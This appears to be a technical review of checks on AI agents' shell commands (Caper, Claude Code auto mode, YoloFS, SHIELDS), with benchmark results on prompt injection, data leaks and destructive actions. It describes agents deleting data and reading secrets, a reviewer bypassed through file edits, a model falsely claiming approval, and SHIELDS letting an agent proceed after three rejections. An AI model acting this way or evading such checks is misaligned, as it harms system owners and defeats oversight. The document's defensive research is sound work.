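The fourth step is necessary because most system calls are routine. On the main benchmark, the median record was 62.5 KB per command, while the median report was 0.9 KB. The report keeps file changes, attempted connections, output and any reads of files that hold secrets. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. It gives the type of a secret, such as a private key, but never copies the secret.

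In one recorded case, an agent ran a script meant to check a project's dependencies, the outside software it relies on. The report showed that the script had read a file of passwords and then tried to connect to three external addresses. The reviewer blocked the command because a dependency check needs neither action. The container's network was off, so nothing had left it.

Caper also handles `make clean`, which text filters can't judge because its instructions are in a separate Makefile. The report would list the files the command deletes when run in a particular folder, so the reviewer could allow it if they are only old build files and block it if they include source code.

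### Two sets of test tasks

The first benchmark comes from Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*. It has 716 tasks in realistic project folders, and it judges what the agent did to the folder rather than what it wrote in its answer. Wu and colleagues used the 682 tasks that need only a shell. The tasks fall into three groups:

| Source of the danger | Tasks used | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in a file or tool output | 275 | A build file contains an attacker's command |
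| A bad choice by the agent | 174 | The agent resets a whole database when a small change would do |
| A warning in the folder | 233 | A settings file shows that the database is in live use |

Hu and colleagues tested 13 models and found harm in 54.7% of runs for the best one, Claude Opus 4.6. They excluded runs in which the agent failed or refused unnecessarily, so their percentages aren't comparable with the figures below.

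Wu and colleagues built the second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, to test hidden harm. It has 102 dangerous tasks, in which a user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file. The harmful code may be in a readable script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each dangerous task has a harmless twin that differs only in the tool's code, so blocking the tool in a twin is always a false alarm.

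The 102 tasks come from only 13 small projects, and they test the weakness Caper was designed to fix. SABER is the more independent test because other researchers wrote it.

### How much harm remained

All systems in this table used the same agent, GLM-5.3-Flash. CARE is the scoring filter for Bash commands, and auto mode is the automatic reviewer in Claude Code.

| Check | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
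|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The difference on SABER is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals, 5.0% to 9.1% for Caper and 12.2% to 18.0% for auto mode, do not overlap. Wu and colleagues had revised SABER's scoring program, the original version of which counted some harmless commands as harmful. Caper also did best under the original scoring, with 9.0% against 16.0% for auto mode.

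The comparison with auto mode may not reflect the product as Anthropic supplies it, because the researchers ran its reviewer on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Caper also ran in a different agent program. The comparison is fairer when Caper replaces the built-in reviewer inside Claude Code, because both reviewers then use the same program and model. In that test, harm on SABER was 10.0% with Caper, which is still a clear improvement.

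The choice of agent mattered even more than the choice of check. DeepSeek-V3.2, an older model, caused harm in 52.7% of SABER tasks when it ran without any approval.

For an administrator, the average also hides a weakness. The next table gives the SABER results for four kinds of harm:

| Kind of harm | No approval | CARE | Auto mode | Caper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information leak | 27.2% | 18.5% | 18.5% | 4.3% |
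| Code tampering | 16.7% | 16.7% | 17.5% | 2.6% |
| File-system destruction | 14.9% | 8.5% | 14.9% | 10.6% |
| Data destruction | 27.3% | 18.2% | 13.0% | 14.3% |

Caper was far better at preventing leaks and tampering, but it wasn't the best at preventing either kind of destruction. The groups of tasks are small, and Caper probably trailed the leader by one task for each kind of destruction. Wu and colleagues don't discuss this pattern, but one possible explanation is that a report can show which data disappeared without showing whether the user wanted to keep it.

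Caper also reduced the share of SABER tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% without approval to 48.6%. The share that the agent declined or paused before any harm rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. Some of those tasks may have had no safe solution. But Caper blocked at least one command in 78.8% of SABER tasks, and because SABER has no harmless versions of its tasks for comparison, we can't tell how many of those blocks were mistakes.

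The 1.0% false-positive rate on YoloFS-Ext counts only cases where Caper blocked the command that runs the tool. Caper blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 tasks (52.5%). Only 102 tasks were dangerous, so it must have blocked a command in at least five of their harmless twins.

### Predicted and observed effects

Running every command in a sandbox takes effort, so a developer might prefer to have a model predict each command's effects. Wu and colleagues tested this on YoloFS-Ext. A model read the command and the files it referred to, following references up to three levels deep, and wrote a prediction for the reviewer.

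| What the reviewer received | Dangerous tasks harmed | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Prediction left slightly less harm than observation, but the difference was only 4 tasks out of 102. The difference in false alarms was much larger. The reviewer blocked 63 harmless twins after prediction and 1 after observation. A reviewer that blocks most things will prevent most harm. Observation gave the reviewer a reason to let harmless commands through, but prediction rarely did. For example, the predicting model couldn't read compiled programs, so the reviewer blocked every harmless one.

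An administrator could tolerate a cautious prediction for a rare and dangerous job, such as changing the firewall on a main server. For everyday repairs, administrators would probably soon turn off a check that stops six in ten harmless scripts.

The result also depends on a capable reviewer. When a weaker model was shown the observed effects, the share of twins it blocked fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The weaker model apparently treated the report of those effects as evidence of safety even when the report showed a problem.

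Removing the changed lines of text files from the report raised harm from 7.8% to 13.7%. All the additional harm came from overwritten files, because without those lines the report showed only that a file's size had changed.

In one example, a user asked for a database migration, a change to how a database organises its records, and the migration tool also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had asked for. Caper's report showed a simple sign of the problem, that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration part of the tool.

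### Delay and cost

The median review took 3.2 seconds, about the same as a review without the report. The sandbox added about 0.5 seconds for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. Each SABER task had about 10 reviews, so the delay came to roughly 40 seconds.

The average cost per task rose from $0.006 without approval to $0.019 with Caper. Most of the increase came from the reviewer, since the average was already $0.017 when the same reviewer worked without a report.

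These figures come from small projects, where the median command finished in less than a tenth of a second. Some system administration commands are much slower. If a Windows update takes 20 minutes, testing it on a copy first adds another 20 minutes.

### YoloFS: changing first and undoing later

Blocking a command uses up one of the agent's turns, so some designs let every command run and rely on undoing the bad ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a Linux file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files that changed and can return to an earlier snapshot. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and decides whether to make them permanent.

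Zhong and colleagues also analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the losses whose outcome was known, 40% were permanent. The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. An agent won't undo a mistake it hasn't noticed, so YoloFS shows it the effects of each command.

In one test, Claude Code ran 11 commands with hidden destructive effects. It noticed and undid the damage in 8 cases, but in the other 3 it mistook the changes for part of the task. For example, one installation script replaced two settings files, and the agent judged the new contents safe. The original files survived because the user hadn't yet accepted the changes.

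YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 answers from the user per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and it completed nearly all the tasks either way.

Wu and colleagues tested the same approach and got less favourable results. On YoloFS-Ext, the agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm. Of the 36 tasks in which it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. Overall, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% for Caper. Leaving the decision to the agent that proposed the command was therefore riskier than giving it to a separate reviewer.

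However, that test included only part of YoloFS. Wu and colleagues rebuilt the part that the agent uses, blocked nothing, and judged the files before any user could review them. A careful user might have rejected many of the 36 harmful results.

If a script sends a password to another computer, restoring the laptop's files doesn't remove the other computer's copy, so the owner has to change the password and find out whether anyone has used it. When a program tries to read a protected file, YoloFS can therefore pause it until the user agrees. Caper lets the program read the file but keeps the network off and withholds the output until the reviewer has decided.

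On SABER, harm was slightly more common with YoloFS (21.2%) than with no approval (19.7%). Wu and colleagues attribute this to leaked secrets, which an agent can't take back. Their results only partly support this explanation, because information leaks were slightly less common with YoloFS (23.9% compared with 27.2%), while file-system destruction was more common. The overall difference is also small enough that it could be due to chance.

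### Changes that a snapshot can't undo

Caper's snapshot covers the files in one Linux container. Much of an administrator's work changes something else:

| Change | Why restoring the container doesn't help | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a cloud database | The database is on the provider's computers | A delay on deletions and a separate backup |
| Disabling an account in a company directory | Directory servers copy the change to one another | A record of the old settings and a tested script to restore them |
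| Updating firmware, the software built into a device's chips | Firmware isn't stored with the container's files | A trial on a spare device of the same model |
| Running a script on every laptop | Each laptop has its own settings and files | A staged rollout |

If Caper had tested the agent's request in the PocketOS deletion with networking off, the report would have shown an attempt to contact Railway but not the loss of the production database, because the request would never have reached Railway. A reviewer might still have blocked the request for using a password from an unrelated file. But if the reviewer blocks every connection to a cloud provider, the agent can't manage anything there.

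Wu and colleagues suggest sending such traffic to a program that records each request and returns a made-up answer. The reviewer could then see that the agent had asked to delete a volume, but not what the volume contained. A script that needs a real answer may also behave differently after a made-up one.

Caper also can't fully undo a command that stops a process, even on a single machine, because it restores files but not the program's unsaved work.

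SABER doesn't test these situations. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their containers don't reproduce cloud permissions, computers with several users, long-running services or company policies. Caper's results therefore provide little evidence of how it would perform on a directory server.

For security responses, Roy and Singh propose starting each action as a dry run and preparing a way to reverse it before running it for real. They used their prototype to test how the system chose a response, but not whether the reversal worked.

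Caper has other limits that also apply to coding. It reviews only shell commands, so the agent's built-in tool for editing files needs a separate check. It observes only one run, but a script that deletes files older than 90 days will delete different files next month. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows how Caper works might evade it, and neither benchmark includes such an attacker. They recommend combining Caper with human review when the stakes are high.

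### Trials on a virtual machine

A virtual machine is a complete computer simulated in software, with its own operating system and disk. It is a better test environment for administration than a container, because it can run Windows with its services, settings and security software. For the slow laptop, the company could proceed as follows:

1. Create a virtual machine with the same version of Windows and the same programs as the laptop.
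2. Add sample files and take a snapshot.
3. Run the repair script.
4. Compare the files, services, accounts and security settings with the snapshot.
5. Restore the snapshot and correct the script if anything unexpected has changed.

The trial would show whether the script turns off the virus scanner or deletes files outside the temporary folders, but not whether the employee needs any of the deleted files, because the copy contains only sample files.

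As the PocketOS deletion showed, the test machine must not hold passwords or tokens that work on live systems. It also needs to resemble the machines the script will run on. If the company's laptops have a second drive and the virtual machine doesn't, the format command in step 6 will fail during the trial.

A trial on a copy also lacks one of Caper's advantages, because the script has to run again on the real machine. An administrator should at least confirm that the script is identical to the one tested and that the target hasn't changed in any important way.

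Many servers are virtual machines, so an administrator can take a snapshot of the real server just before a change. Restoring the snapshot discards everything recorded on the server since then, including any new customer orders. A snapshot is therefore most useful when the administrator pauses the service, makes the change, checks the result and only then lets users back in. It doesn't replace a backup, since it often depends on the same storage as the server.

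### Staged rollout

A script can work on the test machine and still fail on some of the company's laptops. In a staged rollout, the administrator runs it on a few computers, checks them, and then moves to larger groups. The script makes real changes to the first computers, but a mistake caught at that stage affects only a small part of the fleet.

The size of the first group determines which problems it can reveal. Suppose a script breaks 2% of laptops, perhaps because they have an unusual disk driver. If the administrator picks *n* laptops at random from a large fleet, the chance that at least one of them breaks is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>:

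| Laptops in the first group | Chance of seeing the problem |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 150 | 95% |

A trial on 10 laptops would usually miss a fault that affects about 2% of them. In a fleet of 5,000, the script would then break about 100. Choosing the trial laptops deliberately is often better than choosing them at random, because the administrator can include every model, department and version of Windows. A group drawn only from the IT department may contain 50 nearly identical machines.

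The administrator should decide in advance what will stop the rollout, for example any lost file or more than one failed start. Each group also needs enough time for problems to appear. Users will complain the same morning if a laptop won't start, but they may not notice a broken monthly report for weeks.

Complaints won't reveal every kind of damage. For example, few users would report that a script had turned off the virus scanner, so the checks between groups should compare security settings as well as count failures. Stopping the rollout doesn't repair computers that have already run the script, so the administrator needs a tested way to reverse the change before the first group starts.

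## Approval by a person or an automatic reviewer

After a dry run or a trial, a person or an automatic reviewer still has to decide whether the script may run on the real machine. Either can judge only what the request contains, and the decision protects the machine only if the tool then runs exactly what the reviewer approved.

### What an approval request should contain

A complete approval identifies the exact script, the targets, the expected effects, a way back, the approver and an expiry time. The targets should be resolved, which means that the request lists the actual machines and files instead of a description such as "old files". For step 3 of the laptop repair, the deletion of old temporary files, a support tool could ask in either of these ways:

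| Part | Poor request | Good request |
|---|---|---|
| Script | "Run cleanup script?" | `cleanup.ps1`, 14 lines, displayed in full |
| Targets | "This computer" | Laptop LT-0417 and 212 files in `C:\Temp`, with a list that the user can open |
| Expected effects | "Frees up space" | Removes 4.1 GB from drive C; the trial run changed no other files, services or settings |
| Way back | None | The script moves the files to drive D and keeps them there for 14 days |
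| Approver | Anyone at the keyboard | The employee who uses LT-0417, by name |
| Expiry | "Always allow" | One run, within the next 30 minutes |

A program, rather than the model, should fill in the good version from the script and the trial results.

Stopping a process (step 4) needs a separate request, because the user may agree to one change and not the other. The policy denies steps 5 and 6, so they don't appear in any request.

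For larger jobs, Soldani recommends that the plan also specify what is out of scope, which decisions a person still has to make, how someone will test each result, and what the work will affect outside the system. For a single unfamiliar command, he asks, among other things, whether it could display a password and whether a read-only command could provide the same information. On some Bash and PowerShell prompts, Claude Code can explain a command and its risks before the user answers.

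### Tying the approval to one script

Approval for one version of a script shouldn't carry over to the next. A tool can enforce this with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. In PowerShell, `Get-FileHash .\cleanup.ps1` produces a 64-character code. If someone changes the script's minimum file age from 90 days to 9, the new code will look completely different.

The tool stores the fingerprint with the approval. Immediately before the script runs, a separate program recalculates the fingerprint and blocks the script if the two differ. Any edit, even a corrected spelling mistake, therefore voids the approval.

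A fingerprint covers only the data that went into it. If the script reads the folder's name from a separate settings file, someone can change that file without affecting the script's fingerprint. The same problem arises with other scripts it calls and with any arguments supplied when it starts. It's safer to put all of these in one package with the list of targets and take the fingerprint of the whole package. The tool should also store the package where the agent can't edit it between the check and the run.

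The folder's contents can also change after the approval, so the script should move only the 212 files on the list.

*Approval Laundering* (2026) warns that even a correct approval doesn't guarantee that the agent's program carries out the approved action. As a partial safeguard, Claude Code can deny an action if an add-on changes its input after the automatic review, according to Anthropic's documentation.

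### Missing and expired approvals

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, built a monitoring program that checks approvals while an agent responds to an incident. The agent can collect diagnostic information, create a checkpoint (a saved state to return to), apply a repair and send a report. The monitor holds each repair until it confirms that a valid approval arrived within the last six steps and that the agent created a checkpoint within the last three. Both attempted and completed actions count as steps.

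A small language model then worked through four scenarios. With a recent approval and checkpoint, the monitor allowed the repair. It blocked the repair when the approval was missing and when it was too old. In the fourth scenario, it allowed the repair but blocked a report that contained a secret. Each scenario ran only once, so the runs show how the mechanism works but don't measure its reliability. In a separate check of 35 combinations of approval and checkpoint ages, the monitor allowed exactly those within both limits.

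Ferrando chose the limits of six and three steps for illustration. Counting steps is a sensible way to limit an agent because it can change a lot in ten minutes. Clock time also matters, since people may change the machine while the agent waits. An administrator could limit both steps and time, and let the approval expire when either limit is reached.

An approval also has to be for the right incident. In another experiment, six of the agent's eight requests to send a report were unsafe, and some of those six followed an approval for a different incident.

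| What the monitor received | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Legitimate reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and reports, matched by incident | 0 | 0 |
| Approvals and reports, without the incident | 1 | 0 |
| Reports only | 0 | 2 |

In one test, the report included a statement that someone had approved it. The monitor ignored the statement because it accepted evidence only from the program that validated approvals. A support tool needs the same rule, since a model can write "the user has approved this" even when the user hasn't.

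One refusal didn't end the session. After the monitor blocked an invalid request, the agent could still make a valid one.

### Change control, two approvers and emergencies

Most large organisations already have a procedure for approving changes, and generated scripts can go through it too. SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls for an organisation to decide which kinds of change it will control, review each proposed change with explicit attention to security and privacy, and record the decision. The organisation then carries out the approved changes and keeps the records. Another control calls for testing changes before making them final.

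This procedure should apply to running a cleanup script on every laptop, even though it probably would not apply to running the same script on just one.

For the most serious changes, SP 800-53 offers dual authorisation, in which two people must approve. The catalogue lists it for privileged commands, changes to selected systems and the deletion of backups. Both approvers need enough expertise to judge the change. Neither an agent nor a second account belonging to the same person should count as one of the two. The person who requested the script may want the job finished, so the other approver should come from outside that job, such as the owner of the affected service.

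Waiting for a second approval delays the response to an attack. SP 800-53 advises organisations to consider this risk where public safety depends on an immediate response. One solution is for the security team to approve an emergency script in advance. For example, the team could review a script that isolates one laptop from the network, tie the approval to the script's cryptographic hash, and make the script reject the name of any server. The analyst on duty could then run it without a second approval.

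When no prepared script fits, one person can approve the change at once and a second can review it the next working day. The later review won't prevent damage, so this arrangement suits actions that are easy to reverse, such as isolating a laptop but not erasing it. The organisation should count its emergency approvals, because people tend to use a fast route for ordinary work.

### How carefully people review

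Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in its August 2026 article on auto mode that they accept 97%. An approval rate can't prove that people don't read the prompts, though both figures are often taken as proof.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 20 and approves the other 980, so the approval rate is 98%. A reviewer who refuses 20 requests at random also has an approval rate of 98%, but on average approves more than 19 of the dangerous ones. A researcher can tell these reviewers apart only by knowing which requests were dangerous.

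The figures show that most interruptions end in approval. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single requests. People evidently can say no when the question is worth considering. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without seeing any danger in it.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers worked on a coding task in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

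| Reviewer | Dangerous commands refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention as prompts accumulate. However, people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which may explain part of the drop.

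Anthropic ran the experiment on its own product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also had little to lose, because the computers and projects weren't theirs. An administrator on a live server would probably take more care. But even someone who caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers would miss more than half.

The result also suggests that two-person approval would still miss most dangerous commands. If two reviewers each independently catch 13.6% of them, together they catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²). In practice, the second reviewer may rely on the first, which would reduce the gain.

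Other studies suggest why people approve so readily. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 people before a test of permission prompts. Only 3 read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to make them go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions tool makers not to mistake repeated approval for growing trust, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

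Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, users had let actions run without approval prompts, and in 31, the prompts lacked information that users needed. One typical prompt asked permission to run `python3 setup.py` but didn't show the code that determines what the command does.

Narrowing what "Always Allow" permits may work better than telling people to stop using it. In *Options, Not Clicks*, the ordinary system gave a tool unlimited permission when users chose that option, while the researchers' system kept each permission within a specific boundary. An administrator's tool could likewise apply "Always Allow" only to files in a particular folder that are older than 90 days.

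### Commands, plans and finished scripts

The number of decisions depends on what the tool asks people to approve:

| What the person approves | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each command | The approval covers exact text, and the person can stop partway | Many prompts, with no view of the whole job |
| A plan | The person can judge the purpose and order of the steps | The agent chooses the commands later |
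| A finished script | The approval covers the whole job and its exact text | The script can't adapt well to surprises, and a long one is hard to read |

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that existing products mostly have people approve one command at a time, shown as a single raw line. More informative displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after an edit, are reserved for less common kinds of approval.

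A reviewer who approves commands separately can also miss their combined effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a display that links a new request to the agent's earlier actions and their cumulative consequences. If the agent on the laptop asked to delete the originals, such a display could show that the agent had already moved the only backup.

Approving a plan avoids this problem but leaves the method open. Soldani warns that approval of a plan doesn't permit every method of carrying it out. An agent could carry out the plan "free 4 GB on drive C" by deleting temporary files or family photographs.

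For most administrative changes, it is best to approve a finished script. If diagnosis and a trial come first, few surprises should remain, and a person makes one decision about a fixed text. Repairs that depend on unpredictable results work better with an approved plan and separate approval for each risky command.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automatic reviewer. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor, normally start in this mode.

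Many actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code immediately allows built-in tools that only read, and actions that match the user's own narrow rules. It suspends rules broad enough to allow any code to run. It also allows edits to files in the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control. Most other actions go to the reviewer, including shell commands and changes to files elsewhere.

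The review has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If the action passes, it runs. If not, the second stage reviews the same information using step-by-step reasoning and decides whether the action runs.

Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions. They don't receive the agent's explanations, which could lead the reviewer to a bad decision if they are persuasive, or the output of commands, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. The reviewer therefore lacks some context. For example, if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job ID or invented it.

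Anthropic also tried a reviewer that received only the agent's actions. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The published results show how the second stage changes the balance of errors:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary sessions: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
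| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 19 in 20 false alarms, but it more than doubles the miss rate for real overreach. A programmer may welcome that trade-off. On a production server, though, an unnecessary question usually does less harm than a wrong deletion, so a tool for administrators could reasonably have a person review every action the first stage flags.

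If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to take over. When no user is available, it ends the session.

### What auto mode misses

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up proposed code changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The reviewer may also treat approval of one action as permission for a similar one. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests the ability to judge consent separately, by giving guardrails the same operation under different authorisations.

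With only 52 cases, the true rate behind the 17% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed.

Anthropic's later tests were more favourable, although they measured different things. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the reviewer with artificial examples. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. In another commissioned test, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation of that result.

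Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

An independent test produced much worse figures. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 DevOps requests. Each had a clear purpose but left the exact target, the extent of possible damage or the level of risk unclear. The researchers then judged 253 state-changing actions.

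| | Anthropic's first test | Independent stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions missed | 17% | 81.0% |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% | 31.9% of those the reviewer received |

The two tests don't contradict each other. Anthropic measured false alarms on ordinary work, most of which is easy to judge, while the stress test used only requests that were hard to judge. The stress test also counted edits to project files, which bypass the reviewer and made up 36.8% of all state-changing actions. Agents often edited a file when the command they expected to use wasn't available. On cleanup tasks, where this was most common, 92.9% of the dangerous actions got through.

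The bypass explains only part of the difference. Of the 160 actions that the reviewer did receive, it blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the reviewer's model and the information it receives.

The stress test is relevant to administrators because their requests are often vague in the same way. The file-edit bypass also matters more in their work. If an administrator starts the agent in a folder of live settings, a routine edit may take effect without review, and the folder may have no version control to reverse it.

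Administrators can restore some prompts in Claude Code's auto mode by setting rules that require approval. For example, a rule for `Restart-Service` will bring each restart to a person. The user's request to the agent should also identify its target exactly, because auto mode encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

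### SHIELDS: a review that the agent can overrule

An automatic reviewer can also make the right decision and have no effect. In *SHIELDS*, Hamara, Horne and colleagues (2026) describe a system that hardens Linux computers (changes their settings to make them more secure). A scanner checks a computer against security standards from the US Defense Information Systems Agency. For each problem it finds, one agent proposes a repair and two others review it. They call this a dual approval gate and write that the repair agent starts again whenever either reviewer rejects a plan.

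The repair agent's published instructions differ from that description because they let the agent act without approval. The agent gets up to three reviews and, if the reviewer rejects all three plans, is instructed to "proceed with your best plan".

These rejections should be taken seriously. The reviewer is instructed to approve any plan that would work, even an imperfect one, and to reject a plan only if it would cause harm, create a new security risk or fail to solve the problem. A third rejection means the agent has not yet found a plan that meets even this lenient standard.

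The second reviewer's instructions are to confirm that a repair hasn't seriously harmed the computer, for example by checking that important services are still running. This check is useful, but it happens after the repair, so it can't prevent a harmful one.

SHIELDS has one limit that no agent can overrule. Before any repair begins, ordinary code filters out every problem that involves disk partitions or file systems, because a mistake there could erase data or stop the computer from starting.

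Hamara and colleagues tested six models on three virtual machines. The best result was 110 of 150 problems repaired, or 73%. A repair counted as successful if the scanner no longer reported the problem, so the figure doesn't measure whether the computer still worked as intended. The paper doesn't report how often an agent went ahead after three rejections.

The rule makes some sense in a benchmark. Hamara and colleagues note that a reviewing agent can easily become too strict, and an agent that never gets approval would never finish. Each test also began from a clean copy of the virtual machine, so a bad repair did little harm. A real server has no such protection by default, and the researchers leave a formal rollback system to future work.

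After three rejections in a row, Claude Code stops and prompts a person, while SHIELDS instructs its agent to continue. SHIELDS could adopt Claude Code's safer behaviour with a small change to the program that runs commands. The program would block any repair without a recorded approval and, after the third rejection, send the plans and the reviewer's objections to an administrator.
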